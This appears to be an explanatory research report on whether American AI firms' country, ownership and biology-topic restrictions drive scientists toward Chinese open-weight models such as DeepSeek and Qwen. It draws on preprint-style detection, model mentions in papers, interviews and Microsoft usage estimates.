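# Do access restrictions push researchers toward Chinese and other open-weight AI models?

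## Who is shut out of leading AI models, and what they can use instead

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Scientists use them to search the literature, analyse data and plan experiments. The strongest generally available models come from three American companies: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. These companies refuse service in some countries and to some organisations, and some of their models decline many biology questions, no matter who asks. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download. Whether the restrictions push scientists toward these downloadable models depends first on whom the American companies refuse and what those people could use instead.

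### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares these numbers to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text well. The final settings, called weights, hold much of what the model has learned.

The weights of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, stay on servers run by the developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, which is called hosted access. They can use an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a scientist's own software send thousands of requests. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can check where it comes from, who is paying and what it is about, and can refuse it on any of those grounds.

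The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. Once a laboratory has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot take it back. With enough hardware, the laboratory can run the model without an internet connection. It can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the laboratory chooses.

The licence determines what users may legally do with their copy of the model. A permissive licence allows almost any use without asking. The MIT licence, borrowed from ordinary software, lets people use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Permissively licensed weights do not by themselves make a model open-source, a distinction that the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses in Scientific American. The developer can still keep the training data private.

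### Barriers of place and ownership

Each American provider serves only certain countries and territories. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of supported places for its API omitted China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, OpenAI's list for the app, includes some additional territories, such as Greenland and Bermuda, but omits the same ten places. OpenAI gives no reason for the omissions in either list.

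Google's country list for its Gemini API differs slightly from OpenAI's. Google serves Venezuela and Kosovo, which OpenAI leaves out, but not Afghanistan and Myanmar, which OpenAI serves. It also directs people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, so some of them may still have access. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the countries where companies already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) gives the longest count of gaps, with at least 40 countries and territories missing from the ChatGPT list. Surfshark has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells VPNs, which make users appear to be somewhere else, but anyone can check its count against the public list.

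Because companies restrict different countries, a block by one may send researchers to another American company. A researcher in Caracas can use Gemini but not ChatGPT, while one in Yangon can use ChatGPT but not Gemini. Country restrictions can push researchers strongly toward open-weight models only where they overlap. For OpenAI and Google, that means China with Hong Kong and Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba and North Korea. China's own government also blocks ChatGPT, so most Chinese scientists would still need a VPN even if OpenAI opened access to China.

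Location checks cover more than the IP address a request comes from. According to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, users of the Claude.ai app must be physically in a supported place and log in with a phone number from one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says the company may suspend accounts used from an unsupported country and blocks users who pay with a card from one. These checks also apply to travellers, so a Dutch scientist with an ordinary account may be unable to log in while visiting colleagues in Shanghai.

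Companies could get around rules based on location by using Claude through a subsidiary registered in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the rules to ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argues that the law in places like China can compel these owners to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

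For a scientist, then, the employer can matter as much as the address. Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company based in Switzerland, belongs to the Chinese state group Sinochem, and on the wording of the rule a Syngenta chemist in Basel would seem to have no access to Claude. A Chinese postdoc at the University of Basel would, since the rule concerns who owns the institution. (For a time from June 2026 there was also a barrier that no company chose, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models.)

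Free and cheap access has stricter conditions than paid access. Anthropic offers researchers in any field credits of up to $50,000 a project, but excludes legal residents of about a dozen places, including China, Iran, Russia, Myanmar and Sudan. OpenAI and Google both serve Sudan. Anthropic also offers scientists free seats, 10,000 of them worldwide when the scheme opened in August 2026, but the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution has to sign up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years and work at eligible institutions in supported countries. Only degree-granting universities with a high level of research activity are eligible, so a lecturer at a small teaching college in Kenya can get ChatGPT only at the normal price.

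### Barriers of subject, and the way around them

A geneticist in Boston faces none of these obstacles but may still get no answer from the best model. The companies run classifiers, separate filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. These can block legitimate biology questions because much of the knowledge that helps to make a vaccine could also help to make a weapon. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Fable models, the strongest it sells to the general public, would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from the following month, reports that the filters fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they had when the previous version, Fable 5, came out. Questions from life-science research and development still went to the company's Opus models, which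 are weaker. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with good purposes.

These topic refusals affect scientists whom the companies are glad to serve, and they often block access only to the top model. A biologist whose question goes from Fable to Opus still gets an answer, so switching to an open-weight model makes sense only if it beats Opus or refuses less often. Country blocks leave an Iranian biologist with neither model, so we can infer little about one group from evidence about the other.

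Both companies offer vetted access, with fewer refusals for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, but location again affects who can get it. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its specialist family of biology models, to business customers in the United States only in April, and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current ways to get access, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers access to the company's ordinary models. Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser filters.

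| Route | What it gives | Scientists outside the US | Scientists without an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind for organisations | Biology models in two tiers, each with its own approval | Yes, since September 2026 | No: the organisation needs a business agreement with OpenAI |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Free seats for laboratories, no API | No: US universities only | No |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's ordinary models for vetted biology work | The terms name no country | No: OpenAI verifies affiliation |
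| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic's strongest model for professional biology | No: a set of US organisations only | No |

University laboratories outside the United States face an extra step under these terms. If a university has no agreement with OpenAI, a research group in Ohio can apply for the academic plan, but one in Leiden must first persuade its university to sign an agreement. Smaller institutes may also struggle with the paperwork, since OpenAI's biology terms require controls against misuse by insiders, a named person to oversee them, and notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to admit partners in other countries, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can now get access to the successor model through verification programmes. Freelance bioinformaticians have no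 obvious way to get access, wherever they live.

### What anyone can download

Four Chinese model families make up most of the alternative.

- DeepSeek comes from a start-up in Hangzhou that became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence.
- Qwen comes from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, in many sizes, some small enough for a laptop. The open Qwen3 models of 2025 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT and adds a grant of patent rights. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.
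- Kimi comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Its K2 model of July 2025 has an MIT licence with one extra condition: very large commercial products must display the Kimi name.
- GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence.

The differences between these licences hardly matter to an academic laboratory. All of them allow research, modification and publication without asking permission, and none lists which countries may use the model. But each licence applies only to the model released under it, so a developer can put its next model on stricter terms or keep it closed.

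Not all open-weight models are Chinese. Meta popularized open weights with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight model families, though not their most capable systems, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. A researcher in Minsk who downloads one of Google's open models has switched from closed to open weights without using a Chinese model, so claims about "Chinese models" and claims about "open models" need different evidence.

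The quicker of the two basic ways to use an open-weight model is through the developer's own service, an app or API much like ChatGPT. If the developer is Chinese, a Chinese company runs the servers and receives the questions, which is one reason some governments object. Surfshark counts at least nine countries that have restricted DeepSeek. Italy and South Korea did so nationwide, and the others only on government systems or devices, which could still affect a scientist at a state laboratory. A developer may also lack the capacity to take new users. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, because it had too few chips to meet demand.

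The other way is to run a downloaded copy, which keeps researchers' questions on their own machines but requires a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, so a university group would need a large cluster or have to settle for a smaller model. Many users will instead pay a cloud company to run the copy for them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that he expected large hosts such as Databricks to offer K3. That would help a biologist in Boston more than one in Tehran, because an American host has to obey the same US sanctions as OpenAI.

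### What it would mean for a restriction to cause switching

A researcher who is blocked from a model can use a workaround, switch to an open-weight model, or go without. Workarounds include a VPN, a foreign phone number, a colleague's account and a reseller. They are common enough that Anthropic gave continued use by companies from restricted regions as the reason for its ownership rule. They also make usage records less accurate, since a scientist in Moscow with a VPN set to Helsinki appears to be a Finnish customer. Scientists who go without are missing from those records.

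Restrictions cause a researcher to switch only if that person would otherwise have used the closed model. Suppose 60 of 100 scientists in a blocked country use DeepSeek. If 45 of the 100 would have used it even with ChatGPT available, the block moved 15 people, and attributing all 60 to it would overstate its effect fourfold.

The 45 might choose an open model anyway, for many reasons. The most obvious is price. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output, while users of a downloaded model pay only for computing. Some researchers want a model that works well in their own language. Others prefer a product from their own country, or have employers who do. In China, the state has also backed open-weight development, and Stanford HAI credits this support with a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models.

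Local control is a motive specific to research and medicine. A hospital may forbid patient records to leave its network, and an experiment that relies on a closed model can't be repeated once the provider retires that model. Open models still trail the best closed ones, but Kimi K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, and plenty of scientific work doesn't need a stronger model. Stanford HAI notes growing adoption of Chinese models inside the United States, where no country list restricts access.

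China is therefore a poor place to test whether access restrictions push researchers toward open-weight models, however large its numbers. A scientist in Beijing faces both American companies' country lists and the Chinese firewall, but might also choose a Chinese model because of its language, its low price or a preference for national products. Iran, Cuba and Belarus are better tests because the lists exclude them and none has a leading model of its own. The effect of topic refusals can be tested by comparing fields. A virologist and an astronomer at the same American university pay the same prices and work in the same language, but only the virologist regularly runs into the filters. If refusals push researchers toward open-weight models, virologists should have switched more than astronomers, after allowing for those who needed a local model for patient data anyway.

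## What scientific papers show about which models researchers use

Unlike download counts and web traffic, which cover everyone who uses a model, research papers cover only scientists. Most papers state where the authors work, so they can be used to compare countries if the models the authors used can be identified. In 2024 three researchers at American institutions looked for traces of ChatGPT in the wording of abstracts. They found that by August 2023 these traces appeared in a larger share of Chinese abstracts than of abstracts from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. In 2026 a researcher in Stuttgart searched millions of full texts for the names of models and found that scientists at Chinese institutions were choosing Chinese open-weight models about four times as often as scientists with no link to China. At first sight, the two findings about China seem to conflict.

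### ChatGPT where OpenAI did not offer it

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether OpenAI's country list largely kept scientists in China, Russia and Iran from using ChatGPT. Scientists might not admit to using a tool they aren't supposed to have, so the team relied on writing style instead of asking them. Text from the early ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, contained words like "delve" and "intricate" far more often than scientists' own prose did.

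To measure this, the team took abstracts that scientists had posted before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and asked ChatGPT to polish them, with instructions such as "Please polish the following abstract. Be clear". They used 5,000 abstracts from biology and medicine and 20,000 from arXiv, a server for physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. They then trained four standard statistical programs to tell the original abstracts from the polished ones by their words. Each program estimated the probability that ChatGPT had worked on an abstract, and the team counted the abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average of the four was above one half.

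The resulting detector classified about 97% of test abstracts correctly in biomedicine and 94% on arXiv. It also did well on a harder test, which included 70 journal papers whose authors had declared AI help with the writing. Among abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged about 2% in biomedicine, whether or not the authors' country later had access. On arXiv, it wrongly flagged 4.5% from countries that later had access and 2.8% from blocked countries. This difference would make compliance in blocked countries look slightly higher than it was.

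Bao and colleagues ran the detector on preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal. The sample included 233,997 from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, and 106,357 from arXiv, from 2019 to March 2024. They counted a preprint as blocked only if none of its authors worked in a country with legal access. Classifying preprints by the first or last author alone gave similar results. They identified blocked countries using archived copies of OpenAI's list of countries with access. China, Russia and Iran remained blocked throughout, while Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam gained access during 2023.

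The team also looked separately at the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, because a detector trained on ChatGPT might also flag text from other models that write in a similar way. Those weeks ended on February 5, 2023, the day before Google announced Bard. ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public until then, so almost any AI-polished abstract from those weeks must have come from it. The full period, which runs to the end of the data, includes many more preprints but gives less certainty about which model the authors used, although ChatGPT still accounted for about 90% of Google searches for such models.

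For each period the team ran a regression that compared preprints from the same month while allowing for subject. Here is the difference in estimated ChatGPT use between blocked countries and countries with access:

| Preprints | First ten weeks | Full period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | 7.9 points higher in blocked countries |
| arXiv | 2.1 points lower in blocked countries, not statistically significant | 2.2 points higher in blocked countries |
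| Asian countries where English is not an official language, all servers | 0.7 points lower in blocked countries, not statistically significant | 2.2 points higher in blocked countries |

The team detected no effect of the block in the early weeks, but later the detector flagged a larger share of preprints from the blocked countries. By August 2023 it flagged 22.29% of preprints from China, compared with 11.07% of those from countries with access. *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Price, 2025) announced the journal version in *Quantitative Science Studies*. The journal abstract keeps the main conclusion that the restrictions appear ineffective in science.

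One objection is that Chinese scientists had more need of ChatGPT, because a program that polishes English is more useful to people writing in a second language. Use in China might have been 30% without the block, and the block might have pushed it down to 22%. To address this, the last row of the table compares China and other blocked Asian countries with places such as South Korea, where scientists also publish in a foreign language but could use ChatGPT legally. If the block had held down a large demand, use should have been lower in the blocked countries, and it wasn't. This helps, but the comparison matches countries only by language. Pressure to publish in English-language journals may differ a good deal between Shanghai and Seoul, and the regression doesn't measure it.

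### Why this is evidence of workarounds

The detector looked for signs of ChatGPT, a closed model, so researchers in China whose abstracts it flagged had apparently got around the block and used ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues didn't observe how they did this, but describe a market in workarounds that appeared soon after the launch, with people selling approved accounts and middlemen running proxy servers.

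None of that shows scientists switching models. It suggests that in 2023 those who were excluded mostly found a workaround, so they had little reason to look for a substitute. Few substitutes were available, either. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 was still more than a year away.

It is less clear how far the result applies outside China. More than 80% of the preprints in the blocked group came from China on each server, and nearly all the rest came from Russia and Iran. The team plotted these other countries separately, and use there was also higher than in countries with access, though lower than in China. This comparison is useful because Russia and Iran don't share China's firewall or its AI industry. But the published regressions combine all the blocked countries, so they don't estimate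 the effect separately for Russia or Iran.

Two further problems affect the size of the gap. First, Chinese scientists could freely use Ernie Bot for seven months of the full period, so they may have used it for some of the later polishing. The August 2023 figures don't have this problem. Second, abstracts can show only whether scientists used ChatGPT for writing. If American scientists used it for code and Chinese scientists used it for English, comparing abstracts would exaggerate the Chinese lead and might hide a real effect of the block. The finding that many scientists in blocked countries used ChatGPT seems solid, because the flagged share in China was many times the false-alarm rate. The claim that the block did not reduce use at all is much harder to establish.

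### Models that researchers name in their papers

By 2026 the alternatives were far better, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (Dunivin, 2026) examined which models researchers had chosen by then, using 21 million full-text articles from a collection run by the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The study used a dictionary of 159 model names, grouped into 98 families so that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both count as GPT. Some names are ambiguous ("Solar" usually means sunlight rather than the language model SOLAR), and authors often mention a model without using it, so Dunivin trained two programs to read the surrounding passage. One judged whether an ambiguous name meant the model, and the other judged whether the authors had used it. They agreed with the labels in held-out test passages 92% and 89% of the time, respectively.

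A third program removed statements in which authors disclose AI help, mostly with grammar and style, so Dunivin leaves out much of the kind of use that Bao and colleagues measured. Dunivin found 157,446 remaining papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Their research uses a model as a tool or studies the model itself, such as a project that uses Qwen to sort 10,000 interview answers by topic, or one that tests how well GPT diagnoses skin disease.

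About 60% of the papers used more than one model family. Many of these compare models with each other, so the inclusion of Qwen shows only that researchers thought it worth testing. The choice of model is more informative in the other 40%, which used a single family. GPT's share of these single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, by which time open-weight families together had reached 44.0%.

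Most of that growth went to Qwen, a Chinese model family that accounted for 22.0% of single-family papers in 2026, half of all the open-weight choices. DeepSeek had 3.0% and Kimi had 0.1%. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, had 0.7%. Papers lag behind what researchers are using, often by many months, so these figures understate current use of the newest models.

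To see who was choosing open-weight models, Dunivin looked up where each paper's first and last authors worked. Country information was available for 48,129 single-family papers. In 28.9% of these, at least one of the two authors belonged to an institution in China. In another 11.5%, neither did, but at least one had a name that looked Chinese. The remaining 59.6% had no visible connection to China.

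The main analysis is a logistic regression that estimates the odds that a paper used an open-weight model (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't). After adjusting only for publication date, the odds were 2.87 times as high for papers from Chinese institutions as for other papers. Adjusting for research field as well lowered this to 2.13, because researchers in China publish more in fields where researchers everywhere favour open-weight models. With papers by researchers with Chinese names outside China as a separate group, the odds were 2.23 times as high for Chinese institutions, and 1.23 times as high for the separate group, as for papers without a China link. If 30% of papers without a China link used an open-weight model, odds 2.23 times as high would correspond to about 49%.

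A second model separates Chinese open-weight models from all the others. The last column of this table is 100 minus the sum of the two open-weight shares.

| First or last author | Chinese open-weight, 2023 | Chinese open-weight, 2026 | Other open-weight, 2026 | Closed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Chinese name, no Chinese institution found | 0.6% | 15.4% | About the same as the row below | About 66% |
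| No China link | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

### Exclusion or a preference for home products

Researchers in China use closed models less and Chinese open-weight models more. American restrictions could explain this, but so could the ordinary appeal of a domestic product. Dunivin says the data cannot separate the effect of access from the effects of performance, price, language or institutional support. Even so, some of the numbers make one explanation more plausible than another.

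In the table, Chinese models made up about 71% of open-weight choices at Chinese institutions and 33% among papers with no China link. A block on ChatGPT could explain why a researcher in Beijing uses an open-weight model, but not easily why they choose Qwen over Llama, assuming both are about equally easy to download there. If exclusion were the only influence on these choices, the two shares should be much closer.

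Papers by researchers with Chinese names outside China used Chinese open-weight models 6.2 percentage points more often than papers with no China link. Access restrictions can hardly explain this gap, since most of these researchers presumably work in places that the American companies serve. Language, training and professional contacts could. The full gap for Chinese institutions was 27.9 points, so factors other than restrictions can produce a gap at least a fifth as large. The preference for Chinese models is probably stronger in China than among Chinese researchers abroad, which would make that share larger.

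This comparison is imperfect because the name-sorting program makes mistakes and a Chinese name doesn't show a person's citizenship or where they grew up. Hong Kong also has its own country code, so its researchers may well be counted among the Chinese names "outside China". Separate figures for Hong Kong would be useful because the city is restricted under the American lists but outside the Chinese firewall.

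The timing suggests that researchers adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models improved. OpenAI's country list excluded China in both 2023 and 2026, although OpenAI tightened its enforcement in July 2024. Between those years, the share of papers from Chinese institutions that relied on a Chinese open-weight model rose from 2.2% to 37.1%. The share also rose from 0.3% to 9.2% among papers with no China link, whose authors mostly had legal access to OpenAI's models throughout. The block evidently led very few researchers to switch when there was no good substitute. These figures can't show whether a good substitute would have led as many to switch without the block.

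Nearly half of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions still relied on a closed model, as the right-hand column shows, and this is the strongest sign that workarounds had survived. Few of those models can have been Chinese, since GPT, Gemini and Claude account for 54.4% of all single-family papers that year and open-weight models for 44.0%, which leaves 1.6% for everything else. For some of the papers, a co-author in a country with access will have run the model. Even so, a great many researchers in China still seem to have had access to American closed models three and a half years after the block began.

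Closed models were 24 points less common at Chinese institutions than among papers with no China link. If researchers in China would otherwise have used closed models as often as everyone else, the block moved at most about 24 in 100 of their papers to open weights. That figure assumes that price, language and the Chinese firewall had no effect. Closed models were also 6 points less common in the Chinese-name group, and subtracting that gap leaves about 18. Both figures are rough upper limits, and the true effect could be anywhere below them.

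In the papers with known countries, open-weight use rose by 23.1 points between 2023 and 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of this and papers with no China link contributed 9.2. About 40% of the growth therefore came from a group in which most researchers could have paid for GPT or Claude, so exclusion probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Dunivin, for example, worked in Stuttgart, where OpenAI does business. Dunivin used OpenAI's coding agent to help build the software, but used a DeepSeek model to label thousands of training passages.

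All these figures depend on knowing where the authors work, and that information is often missing for the papers most relevant to this question. Dunivin could find a country for 82.1% of the single-family papers that used closed models, but for only 65.9% of those that used open-weight models and 39.5% of the 2026 Qwen papers. The regression understates the Chinese lead if the missing papers came mostly from China, and overstates it if they came from a wide mix of countries. In 2026, countries were also missing more often for authors with Chinese names, which makes an understatement somewhat more likely.

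### What the papers leave out

Dunivin gives no separate figures for Russia, Iran, Belarus or Cuba. Papers from Tehran and Boston fall in the same group if they have no Chinese author. Anyone could fill this gap fairly easily, because the code and the list of papers are public. They could compare, say, Iran with Turkey, or Belarus with Lithuania, to see whether researchers used a closed model at all and, if they didn't, whether they picked Qwen or Llama. There might be too few papers from the smaller countries to conclude much.

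The papers also can't show whether topic refusals drive biologists to open-weight models. Of the single-family papers whose field is known, 55.9% are in computer science and 12.3% in medicine. Only about 0.1%, or some 60 papers in three and a half years, are in immunology and microbiology, where virologists would appear. Dunivin adjusted for research field but published no model shares for individual fields. The large share of computer science papers also matters because computer scientists who want to retrain a model or look inside it would need the weights even if they had unlimited free access to GPT.

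Excluded scientists may have first used workarounds and then switched models, but the two studies don't establish this, because neither follows the same people over time and they measure different things. A researcher in Nanjing could have used Qwen to process data in 2026 and ChatGPT to polish the abstract. Bao and colleagues would correctly have counted that person as a ChatGPT user, and Dunivin as a Qwen user.

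### What scientists say when asked

Surveys could in principle show why researchers chose a model, but the large international ones mostly cover whether people use AI and for what. In a survey of almost 5,000 researchers by the publisher Wiley, summarised by NISO (2025), most had heard of ChatGPT and had used or tried it, and few were familiar with other tools. Another publisher, Elsevier, surveyed 3,000 researchers (*Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time*, 2025). According to *Confidence in Research Report*, a summary of the results, 71% of those who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT. China had the highest share of researchers using AI for work, at 69%, against 58% worldwide. So exclusion doesn't seem to have left Chinese scientists without AI, but these figures don't show which models they had.

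Authors disclose AI use too rarely for their disclosures to show which models researchers in each country use. Among 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards, *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) counts 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. ChatGPT was the tool that authors named most often, and it and its relatives account for 99 of the 135 declarations in *Patterns and Purposes* (2025). Scientists in a blocked country also have an extra reason not to disclose AI use, since naming ChatGPT would mean admitting in print that they had broken its terms.

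The most useful evidence from a blocked country other than China comes from Moscow. *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian science"; Стрельцова, Юдин and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 leading Russian scientists between June and October 2025. It ranks general-purpose AI services by how often the scientists mentioned them. ChatGPT came first and DeepSeek second, followed by the American search service Perplexity and then the two main Russian products, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Kimi and Qwen ranked lower.

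Russia has its own models, so a preference for domestic ones would work against DeepSeek there. But the scientists interviewed generally didn't want the Russian models, complaining of weak English, poor translation, awkward interfaces and more frequent invented answers. One engineer in Saratov found them inferior to DeepSeek and Perplexity, and said they couldn't do the web searches he needed. Russians in general were less dismissive, at least in a 2025 poll where YandexGPT came ahead of DeepSeek (TASS, *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025*, 2025).

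Several interviewees started using ChatGPT almost as soon as it appeared, although OpenAI has never served Russia. That fits the preprint evidence on workarounds. The reasons the scientists gave for using DeepSeek were mostly about quality, though its second place might be a sign of switching. A chemist in Bashkortostan used it to translate his articles into English because its translations needed at least ten times fewer corrections than those from Google or Yandex. He could use both of those services freely, and he did not compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT. The report's summary of obstacles includes poor results, a shortage of computing power and short funding cycles as examples, but not blocks by foreign companies.

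The sample of thirty people is small and unusual. The team sent nearly 400 personal invitations to scientists with strong publication records, and many who declined said they lacked experience with AI. Those who agreed were probably keener and more resourceful than most, and so better at getting access to ChatGPT. In a brief from the same institute, ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ's *Искусственный интеллект в науке* (2025), however, respondents rated their supply of foreign systems such as ChatGPT at only 2.71 out of 5, and of Russian ones even lower. By July 2026, AI use had reached 85% of scientists, according to an analyst quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *A high level of AI usage does not necessarily indicate its effectiveness* (2026), which also lists dependence on foreign digital services among the problems.

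The evidence lacks a comparison with a similar country that has access, such as Kazakhstan, which OpenAI serves and where many scientists also work in Russian. The block explains little of DeepSeek's popularity in Russia if researchers in Almaty mention DeepSeek about as often as those in Moscow do, but it probably matters a good deal if they hardly mention it.

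## Market-share and download data from blocked and open markets

Research papers contain little data on Belarus, Cuba or Iran, where the effect of the American country lists should be easiest to see. Microsoft has usage estimates for all three, but they cover all AI users, of whom scientists are a small part. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), DeepSeek had 89% of the AI market in China in late 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but very little in Israel or South Korea.

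### DeepSeek's share of each market

Two news stories about the same research add more countries. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (ClickOrlando, 2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) gives higher figures for Ethiopia (18%) and Zimbabwe (17%). The stories appeared less than a week apart, and neither explains the difference.

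Criddle also lists the ten countries where DeepSeek has its largest share, in order: China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran, Syria, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea. OpenAI and Google both refuse to serve the first six, while OpenAI serves the last four. The ranking is very likely related to these restrictions.

The ranking also allows a partial comparison between Russia and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan isn't in the top ten, so DeepSeek's share there is at most Zimbabwe's 17%, at least 26 points below Russia's 43%.

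### How Microsoft made the estimates

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless the owner opts out, and the data show visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the Russian GigaChat. The team ignores people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. It then multiplies three numbers:

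AI users as a share of working-age people = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × a factor for phone use

The phone factor comes from each country's general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. The team mixes a country's figure with the world average where unusually few people share their data. For example, if people in a country share data at half the usual rate, the team weights the two figures equally.

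The paper doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated DeepSeek's share, presumably from the same visits. If so, the shares measure the popularity of the free chatbot on DeepSeek's servers and leave out laboratories that run a downloaded copy on their own machines. Many of the chatbot's users in Minsk may not know or care that the weights are public.

The list of 19 services also makes the Chinese figure look too high. It includes Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots but not Kimi or ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Unless Microsoft added them later, the 89% is DeepSeek's share of a market that excludes some of its main rivals.

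Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Workarounds could also inflate DeepSeek's measured share, because someone in Moscow who reaches ChatGPT through a reseller's website isn't counted as visiting any of the 19 services.

Microsoft is an interested party, since its Copilot competes with DeepSeek, which Microsoft has banned its employees from using. Its president, Brad Smith, told Criddle that Chinese subsidies let DeepSeek undercut American companies, and called for development banks to help African countries build data centres. A large DeepSeek share helps that argument. But exaggerating DeepSeek's popularity everywhere wouldn't produce a gap between Belarus and South Korea.

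Bright Simons, vice-president of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, made the broader objection in the same article that nobody could measure DeepSeek's progress on the continent in a "scientifically rigorous way". Microsoft's methods support his view. Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda have so little traffic that Misra and colleagues give them a single pooled figure for overall AI use. Yet Microsoft has separate DeepSeek shares for Ethiopia and Eritrea, which must rest on the same sparse data. The published figures for Ethiopia also conflict, with one newspaper reporting 18% and another outlet no more than 14%.

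Other evidence conflicts with Microsoft's account of AI adoption in poor countries. Desmarais, in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, cites an OECD survey of over 14,000 people in which young people in the global south were taking up AI faster than those in the north, whereas Microsoft found adoption growing almost twice as fast in the north. Data from desktop computers could easily miss young people who only have a phone.

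The estimates for Africa are therefore good enough to show that DeepSeek has a noticeable following there, but not to rank Ethiopia against Uganda. The estimate for Belarus is more reliable, because the paper doesn't list it among the countries with limited data, and only an enormous error could turn a share like South Korea's into 56%.

### How much of the gap a block could explain

A rough test is to compare the blocked countries with two groups of countries that have access, one rich and one poor. In the table below, DeepSeek's share is 5% in the rich group and 15% in the poor group.

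The first figure is the upper limit of the lowest band on Microsoft's map, and it is consistent with the company's estimate that DeepSeek usage in Africa is two to four times that of other regions. The second figure is between the two sets of African figures.

| Blocked country | DeepSeek's share | Points above rich countries with access | Points above poor countries with access | Most of the gap with rich countries that a block could explain |
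|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 56% | 51 | 41 | 80% |
| Cuba | 49% | 44 | 34 | 77% |
| Russia | 43% | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Iran | 25% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Syria | 23% | 18 | 8 | 44% |

DeepSeek's share is about 10 points higher in the poor countries than in the rich ones. OpenAI serves both groups, so its list of supported countries can't explain that difference. If whatever causes the difference also adds 10 points in Belarus, the block can explain at most the other 41 of the 51 points there, or about 80%.

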